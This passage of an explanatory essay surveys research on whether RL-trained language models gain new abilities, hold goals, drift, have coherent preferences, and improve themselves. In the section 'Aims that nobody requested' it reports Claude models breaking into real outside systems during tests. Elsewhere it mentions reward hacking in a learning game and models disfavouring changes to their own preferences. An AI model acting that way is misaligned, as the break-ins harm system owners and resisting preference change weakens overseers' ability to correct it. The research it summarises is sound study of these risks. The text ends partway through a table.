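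On a hypothetical test of ten problems, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After training, the model solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three. On the first attempt, the trained model scores 63% and the base model 5%. If each model gets 64 attempts per problem and needs only one success, the base model's score rises to about 96%, while the trained model's score can't exceed 70%. Training has made the model far more useful but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

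Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read one base model's reasoning for correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions about as much probability as its own most likely solutions, though they checked only two problems.

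Some of the newest evidence supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 maths problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Longer training improved the model's reasoning somewhat, but much of the gain came from learning to present answers in the required format.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied a model with one billion weights at 13 points during training. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and tested how well they could detect these mistakes from the model's internal activity. They could do so about equally well throughout, while the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. This suggests that training didn't change how the model represented mistakes. But the gain was small, and the model was small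 and had already had other post-training, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when accuracy rises from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Evidence of new abilities

Yue and colleagues said that longer training, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, might give a different result. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) recount in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that a 2025 study, ProRL, argued that prolonged training can make a model solve problems that its base model fails even after many attempts.

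Nobody knows everything in a large model's training text, so Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language in which short strings of letters can be replaced by single letters. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The training text contained only single replacements. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the network for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens.

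Making one replacement at a time took too many tokens on the harder problems, so the network needed shortcuts such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The base network solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts it had never seen. With more tokens, the base network might have solved some of them one replacement at a time, so its failure doesn't show that it lacked the rules. Reinforcement learning gave it the new ability to combine those rules into shortcuts.

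The experiment's result also depended heavily on the base model. When the original text rarely contained several reductions in a row, the shortcuts never became common, no matter how long the reinforcement learning went on.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment, this time training Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. They first taught it to remove one part of a circuit at a time. Reinforcement learning again produced shortcuts. The model used one shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although nobody had demonstrated that shortcut and no training problem had required it.

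Evidence from tool use is weaker, though the tasks are more realistic. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that require two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 and the trained model 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. It showed no gain on mathematics, which wasn't part of its training.

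The comparison with imitation is more convincing. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems, and that copy solved only 73 questions. Nine questions were solvable only by the model trained with reinforcement learning, and one only by the imitator. For this kind of task, practising and getting a score taught the model more than copying good examples.

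Overall scores can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but no longer solved others that the base model could, so the overall score barely reflected the gains. Still, 256 failures don't prove that a problem was beyond the base model, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would fail that many times in a row about 60% of the time.

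As the four-answer example shows, group-relative scoring gives a model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a teacher supply worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of a model's ability. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to use the new methods reliably. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The result shows that models can exceed the limits of their base versions, but these models needed outside help to do so.

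### Parts from prediction, wholes from training

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Select and Improve* (2026) taught some models to solve problems by working forwards, others by working backwards, and a third group to choose between the two at random. Reinforcement learning then helped the third group learn which method suited each problem. It also helped models extend a method they knew to longer problems, but models taught only one method never learned the other.

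Zhu and colleagues explain how the same process can produce behaviour that looks entirely new. They recorded successful runs by a trained agent on computer tasks and measured how likely the base model was to take each action. The individual actions were only slightly less likely than the base model's own. But over a whole run, including the written reasoning, the trained model typically assigned the text around 10⁹⁹ times as much probability as the base model did. That number exaggerates the practical gap, since the base model might have succeeded in different words. Still, small changes at each step can add up to behaviour that a base model would almost never produce.

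Agency therefore came mostly from further training, which built on abilities the models had learned from predicting text. A base model can often write the right next action, and sometimes a whole solution, which is more than many sceptics expected of a text predictor. But it lacks the tendency to keep choosing actions that lead to the goal and to recover when one fails.

The pass@k results also make base models look more capable than they would be as agents, because they count a success even if the model can't tell which attempt succeeded. Someone with an answer key can pick the one correct solution out of 256, but an assistant booking a restaurant can't make 256 bookings and check afterwards which was right. During reinforcement learning, a score identifies the successful attempts, and in all these experiments people decided how attempts were scored.

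## Do today's agents hold to goals, and do they choose goals of their own?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching goals that people have chosen and scored. An agent trained this way might still leave some of its abilities unused, or lose track of its goal during a long task. It's also unclear what such an agent does when nobody gives it a goal.

### Does a model use the abilities it has?

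When an agent fails at a task, it may lack a skill or may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these cases. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from acting at random, and R* is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A result of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

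R* is the hard part to estimate. In one task, a model has three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10%. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate one block's height. They then estimated R* by simulating the towers the model would have built if it had measured every block that carefully. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, careful measurement would give 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

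A model that measures badly even when measuring is its only task can still score 1, because the formula compares the model only with itself.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest on the tower task, and their shortfalls could be due to chance. Every model took fewer readings per block when it had to build a tower than when it only had to measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once and built a poor tower.

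Long prompts don't seem to be the main cause. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers walked them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't come close to closing the gap, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. However, all the tasks involved blocks, and developers may have trained some models to finish quickly, which conflicts with taking twenty measurements. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies. All eight models are much older than the agents that now finish week-long projects, so their individual scores matter less today than the finding that a model can have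 an ability without using it.

### Looking for the goal inside the model

Test scores can't show whether an agent that takes a wrong turn has stopped pursuing the goal or is mistaken about where it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, as it moved through mazes one square at a time. The model received the whole maze as text, including the square it had to reach.

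The model made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the layout rather than following a habit such as always trying one direction first. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In a maze with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal 71% of the time in that maze, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a goal learned from the training text interfered with the one in the prompt.

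The researchers trained small networks to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The resulting maps were rough, placing the goal on average less than two squares from its true position. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the internal map. Some of those matches must be luck, since on many squares two of the four possible moves lead towards the goal. Even so, the model often seems to have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map.

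The activity also contained traces of a plan. Before the model wrote out any reasoning, a decoder could predict its first five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, the decoder was better at predicting the next move (66.5%, up from 41.5%) but worse at predicting long sequences.

This is closer to planning in the world than the rhymes and articles in the experiments on base models, although GPT-OSS-20B has had post-training and its world is a small grid. The evidence that the model uses the map is also incomplete. When the researchers altered single layers at the points where they had read the map, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they altered all layers at once, and only at certain other points in the text.

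### Goal drift over long runs

Over a long job, an agent can gradually stop pursuing the goal in its instructions, which researchers call goal drift. Arike and colleagues measured this over more than 100,000 tokens in *Technical Report* (2025). Every agent they tested tended to drift more when it had to adapt over a long period and other goals competed with the assigned one. The agents also became more likely to copy patterns from the record of earlier events as that record grew.

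Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Each agent ran a fictional investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages pressed it to buy environmentally friendly stocks instead. At each step they calculated:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) / T

A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and T is the total budget. An agent with 70% of its budget in profitable stocks and 30% in green ones has a drift of 0.3.

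The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted and had them manage the fund for the next 10 steps. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

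Another experiment changed the instructions partway through, from making profit to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. For Qwen3-235B, this is weak evidence of commitment to a goal, because it had readily abandoned profit when it inherited a record of another agent doing so. In both experiments it continued the pattern in its context, as one would expect of a system that first learned by continuing text.

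The results may not carry over to other kinds of work. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to decide which patients to see first, an inherited record had quite a different effect. Thirty steps is also short compared with a week-long software project. Still, an agent that takes over another agent's notes is in much the same position as these fund managers, and most of the models in the trading experiment could not reliably undo the mistakes they inherited.

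### Are the failures systematic?

An agent with a steady goal of its own should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail this way by splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is 10, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

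Hägele and colleagues used versions of this formula for multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They generally ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models at least 30 times on each item. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Even on the same question, longer runs were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the pattern can't be due only to harder questions usually taking more reasoning.

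On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of the smaller models. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed level or fell as size increased, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues ran an experiment that bears directly on the original claim about prediction. They trained networks of several sizes to predict the steps of an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface, then had each network carry out the search from its own predictions. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but the bias in their searches fell faster than the variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

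Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence that accidents are likely is better than their evidence that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is unlikely. Most of the test items had a right answer and offered the model little else to pursue, so scattered mistakes on science questions reveal little about goals. Consistent failures don't necessarily come from a goal either. Their measure would count GPT-5's failures on the METR tasks it never completed as pure bias, though a missing skill could easily explain them.

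Hägele and colleagues also point out that their conclusion might not hold if developers reward the wrong thing. More capable models could then get better at pursuing it, and bias would come to dominate. They believe their own tasks involved no serious problem of this kind.

### What agents do without a task

None of these tests can show whether agents choose their own goals, because each test supplies one. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) instead told agents, "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each agent could store notes and send messages to a person, who replied but didn't start conversations. Each agent ran for ten cycles, and its output from one cycle became its input for the next. Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the runs into three patterns.

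| Model | Carried out projects | Experimented on itself | Reflected on its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one run, o3 began by reviewing ant colonies from its own knowledge. Ants mark good routes with scent, and some search algorithms imitate this. By about the third cycle, o3 had proposed adding a repellent scent for bad routes. It then worked out the mathematics and wrote a program. It could not run the program, so it checked it by reasoning through the code and found four bugs. In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to send a message about predictability. It read its notes about itself instead, then designed a new experiment with a less specific prediction.

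Nobody had suggested the projects on ants or self-prediction, and the agents kept to them for several cycles. This is better evidence of goal choice than Voyager's behaviour in Minecraft, where the model was prompted to discover as many different things as possible.

It still isn't very strong evidence. Szeider's instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must choose what to explore, so a model could explore simply because it had been told to. The instructions also said that the agent exists in cycles, which may have prompted some of the agent's reflection on its own nature. Most of the models ran on settings that allow little randomness, so some similarity between runs of the same model is unsurprising. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, not real self-awareness.

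One GPT-5 agent built itself a system for managing its knowledge. That is the closest any of the described projects came to self-improvement, but nobody measured whether the system made the agent better at anything.

### Choosing what to learn

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people in a potion-brewing game. On each turn, the player chooses one of six potions to attempt, picks ingredients, and learns only whether the recipe was right. Some potions need two ingredients and others four, and some of the harder recipes build on easier ones. After some practice, players have 144 turns to attempt any potions they like, followed by a surprise test on all six.

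The human data came from 175 people. They earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so trying to learn them was largely their own choice. Molinaro and colleagues ran five models 50 times each on a text version of the game: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments.

People brewed the potion they had chosen on 40% of turns and got 64% right on the test. They tended to learn one recipe after another and then practise them in rotation. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the game but scored lower on the test, because they had mostly repeated recipes they already knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. These three models also chose easy potions more often than people did.

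Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It was about as willing as people to try hard potions and to switch between them, and its test score was nearly perfect. It still spread its choices less evenly. Molinaro and colleagues measured this spread by entropy:

entropy = − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion i. Choosing all six equally often gives the maximum of ln 6, or 1.79, and always choosing the same one gives 0. People averaged 1.67, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly lower.

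Runs of the same model also differed from each other much less than people did. Asking the models to reason first, or to act like the students in the original study, made little difference overall. Molinaro and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they gave everything in the game an invented name, and when GPT-5.4 played the original version on a computer screen.

They describe the repetition by GPT-5 and Qwen3 as a kind of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a known way to get positive feedback. That may be a little harsh, because repeating a recipe that works is sensible if the point of the game is to brew potions. It looks like a failure only if you think the point is to learn, as most of the human players apparently did.

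The models chose their goals from six that people had written. They differed from people mainly in exploring less. This matters because a model with a general ability to set goals would have to spend effort on skills that bring no immediate success in order to improve itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show that a model can do this in a small game.

### Do models have stable preferences?

A system that chooses its own goals needs some basis for preferring one outcome to another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that large models already have one. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which outcome they would prefer in each of many pairs. They also switched the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards the first.

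They then looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Models don't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the value in brackets is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer finds the μ and σ² that best match the model's answers. If the match is good, the answers fit a single ranking.

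The match improved as models became larger and more capable. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. Mazeika and colleagues found such circles in less than 1% of the sets of three outcomes they sampled, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss. They could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

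The researchers calculated that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though none actively resisted a change.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. To connect the preferences with behaviour, they asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This connects the preferences with what the models say, but it does not show that the models would act on them.

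In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function fitted to one set of choices may not predict the next set. If a model would rather a town got a clinic than a museum, for example, it should also prefer a clinic with more doctors to the same museum. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. Each set of seven comparisons with the same other outcome passed if the model never became less likely to choose the outcome as it got better.

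On average, only 59.5% of the sets passed. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. Larger models didn't clearly do better. From smallest to largest, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed 25%, 54% and 41% of the time without reasoning, and 58%, 74% and 59% with it.

This test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in a set counts as failure. If each of the six steps between versions had the same independent chance of going the right way, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that chance was about 92%. The models' choices therefore followed a clear trend with frequent exceptions, which is far from random but less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues describe.

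The only base model in the test, GLM-4.5, passed 10% of the time, while its post-trained version without reasoning passed 80%. This seems to support the view that stable preferences come from post-training, but Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from its probabilities and the other models from their repeated answers. Probabilities can shift slightly with any change of wording, while a model that gives the same answer 20 times out of 20 shows no dip. On a less strict measure of the overall trend, the base model did as well as almost any other model.

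Other researchers have varied how they question models. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking about moral choices in several phrasings exposes inconsistencies that a single phrasing hides. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that forcing a model to choose between two options makes its answers highly sensitive to framing. Mazeika and colleagues did check for this, and their results held up when they rephrased or translated the questions.

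The task in which a question is asked seems to matter more than the question's wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make choices of this kind while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but rankings within a subject varied considerably. The rates at which the models traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of 2.47. If a model valued one life in Japan as much as ten in the United States in one context, a change of that size would make the ten about four or 25 in another.

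People also write differently on Reddit and in school essays without changing their values, so some of this variation may come from the model fitting its answers to each kind of text. But if the answers depend on genre, the answer to a question asked without any such context may too, which makes it hard to tell which preferences are the model's own. Specific figures, such as the one about Japanese and American lives, are unreliable measures of what a model values, though the broad preferences are more reliable.

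### When does a preference count as a desire?

In Soares's thin sense of the word, an agent "wants" whatever it keeps steering towards, but many philosophers require more. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires through some combination of internal representations of the world and dispositions to act.

They think language models meet the first condition. In one of their examples, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A second network could then predict from the first one's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. As with the planned rhymes, researchers also have to edit the activity and check that the output changes to match. The maze map inside GPT-OSS-20B has not clearly passed this second check.

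The other condition is harder to meet. The system's behaviour has to be stable enough that the best explanation is that it is promoting a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein find that language models' behaviour in games suggests they meet this condition but doesn't establish it.

Later experiments have produced evidence both for and against desires in this sense. GPT-5.1 went back to maximising profit even after inheriting a record of doing the opposite, and that stability is evidence for a desire. Preferences that change with the genre of a text are evidence against one. A system also doesn't have to choose a desire for itself to have one in this sense. If GPT-5.1 wanted profit, it was because it had been instructed to pursue it.

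### Aims that nobody requested

The most serious evidence that agents act on aims of their own comes from real incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

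Nobody wanted those break-ins, so the models did set aims that no person had approved, but these aims were subgoals. The models broke in because doing so seemed to help with the assigned task, just as the assistant planning a birthday dinner looks for a restaurant without stairs. Unlike that assistant, which respects what the family cares about, the models ignored the interests of the systems' owners.

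An agent with a goal of its own would sometimes sacrifice its task for that goal, or keep acting after the task was over. The Claude models did nearly the opposite, putting the task ahead of signs that they should stop. Such overreach can do as much damage as a hidden goal. It can also be hard to distinguish from the pursuit of one, because access to more computers would help with almost any goal. To find out whether an agent has goals of its own, researchers would have to test whether, given the chance, it pursues something that doesn't help with its task.

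## Can a language-model system improve itself?

An agent doesn't need a goal of its own to improve itself, because a person can simply give it that task. Since 2022, researchers have built many systems that change their own training data, weights or code and perform better afterwards. Nearly all of them use the same loop: propose a change, try it, score the result, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. If a is the current version, a′ the changed one and S the score, each round follows this rule:

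next version = a′ if S(a′) > S(a), otherwise a

A self-improvement loop can keep a change without anyone knowing why it works. If an assistant that books restaurants starts calling them in alphabetical order and more of its bookings succeed that week, the loop keeps the new order, even if the increase was due to chance.

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter design called the Gödel machine. It searches for mathematical proofs about its own code and changes that code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it is expected to perform. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes how later systems replaced the proof with testing.

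*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a system cannot, in practice, prove that a change to itself will be an improvement. An extra testing tool that helps a coding agent in one setup may confuse it in another. Trying the tool is much easier than proving what it will do, but a change can pass a trial and still make the system worse.

### Training on its own answers

An early example is the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. They gave GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers each. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning they had kept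 and repeated the process.

STaR reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 60% for the same model trained to answer without reasoning. So even a pure predictor could improve by learning from its own writing, though people ran the loop and used an answer key to select what the model would learn from. Some bad reasoning could still be selected, because a model that guesses among five options is right a fifth of the time.

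STaR needs a supply of questions, whereas in R-Zero (2025) the model writes its own. R-Zero starts with two copies of a model. The Challenger writes maths problems, and the Solver attempts each one several times. If p is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer, the main part of the Challenger's score is:

1 − 2 |p − ½|

The Challenger scores 1 for a problem on which five of the Solver's ten attempts agree, and 0.2 for one on which nine agree. This rewards problems at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Solver then trains on these problems, treating its own most common answer to each as the right one.

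Over three rounds, the average maths score of a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose by about 6.5 points, mostly in the first round. But as the problems got harder, the share of the Solver's most common answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, so by the third round the Solver was learning a wrong answer to more than a third of its problems.

### Writing its own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model decide how to present new information to itself. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage, writes notes on its implications, and trains on those notes. It then has to answer questions without seeing the passage again.

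SEAL uses reinforcement learning to teach a language model to write useful notes. The model writes five sets of notes for each passage, and a separate copy of the model trains on each set. The original model then learns to imitate the set that produced the copy with the best answers. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of this on a model with 7 billion weights, using 50 passages at a time.

| Training material | Questions answered correctly |
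|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, so the form of the material mattered a lot. The small model also learned to write notes that helped it at least as much as notes from the much larger GPT-4.1.

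Each additional round improved SEAL less. As it took in one passage after another, it gradually lost what it had learned from earlier ones. It also needed ready-made questions about every passage. Testing one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, so testing the 250 sets in a round one after another would take two or three hours.

SEAL also had little freedom in how it changed itself. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle write any program for updating itself, but SEAL could only supply data and settings to a fixed training procedure. In a second experiment, SEAL chose such settings for a few simple visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before reinforcement learning. With settings that people had worked out, the model solved all of the puzzles.

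### Rewriting its own code

A program that improves other programs can also work on itself. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called the improver. It sends a piece of code to a language model, asks for better versions and returns the one that scores highest. They then gave the improver its own code to improve:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

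Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, and L is the language model, which never changes. The score û is the average quality of the solutions that an improver produces for other tasks.

The main task was to find a hidden pattern in strings of ones and zeros when some of the labels were wrong. With GPT-4, the average score on new examples rose over the first three rounds. One of the resulting improvers also beat the original on five tasks not used in those rounds. On a type of logic puzzle, its solutions scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original improver. On a problem of assigning facilities to locations, the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

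With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same loop lowered the average score, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. The score of Mixtral, an open model, also fell, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 had started ahead of GPT-4, at 65% against 61%, so doing well at a task didn't make a model good at improving the code that tackles it. A mistake in the improver can do more damage than one in an ordinary solution because it can spoil everything the improver produces afterwards. Three models are too few to show whether the ability to improve such code appears suddenly.

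Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine lets a whole coding agent rewrite itself. Instead of keeping only the best version, it builds up an archive of agents. Each step goes roughly like this:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to its code, which creates a new agent.
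4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20% to 50% in 80 steps over about two weeks. The agents learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. Two of the changes that led to the final agent temporarily lowered the score, so a loop that kept only improvements would have rejected them.

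Luck can't explain a gain of this size. If 80 agents could each solve 20% of such tasks, the luckiest would score about 33% on a test of 60 tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested the most promising agents on 200 tasks, where luck matters less. The new code also helped when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the original agent scoring 19% and the final one 59.5%.

The AIDE² system applies the loop to an agent that does AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that their company, Weco, ran it for eight days without human intervention. The agent had a fixed budget to train models, solve optimisation problems and improve other agents' scaffolds. AIDE² then scored the agent's solutions on data the agent had not been given.

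AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of an agent and kept seven, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any task in the loop. The original agent had kept refining its best solution so far, while the final agent divided its effort among five strategies and used much shorter prompts. Two further runs also produced gains, keeping two and four rewrites, though the first run's seven may have been better than usual.

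### Speeding up the machinery

A system can also improve the infrastructure that trains and runs it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs, tests every version automatically and builds on the best ones. Engineers supply the original program and the test.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so Gemini helped to speed up its own training. A large gain in one component may still do little for the whole. Here, the figures imply that the calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

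### A model that judges its own work

All of these systems except R-Zero got their scores from outside the model, such as from an answer key or a test program. Open-ended research rarely has either. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore had one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, do the work, judge it and propose improvements.

In Lee and colleagues' method, copies of the model work as a team on tasks such as testing a trading strategy. The model writes instructions that set each copy's role, the order of work and what each copy must report back. It compares the team's result with the best so far, then revises the instructions. Once it has good instructions, it trains on records of its best runs. The researchers remove the instructions from those records so that the model learns to organise a team without them. The trained model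 then begins the next cycle.

After two cycles, the model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token as before on four research benchmarks. Some of this gain came from using fewer tokens. The score itself rose only from 0.473 to 0.482 on DSBench, and from 1.58 to 2.40 on MLR-Bench. The model showed no gain on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line.

The model also became a better judge, although it was trained only on doing the tasks. Its judgments agreed with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 73% of cases at first and 93% after two cycles. Those stronger models were not part of the loop, so their agreement is better evidence of improvement than the model's evaluation of itself, but language models may share some biases.

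### Did any of them choose a goal?

| System | What it changed | Who set the goal | What did the scoring | Did gains continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Its training data | Researchers | An answer key | For a time, then levelled off |
| R-Zero | Its practice problems | Researchers | Agreement among its own answers | Mostly in the first of three rounds |
| SEAL | Its weights, through its own notes | Researchers | Questions with known answers | Little after two rounds |
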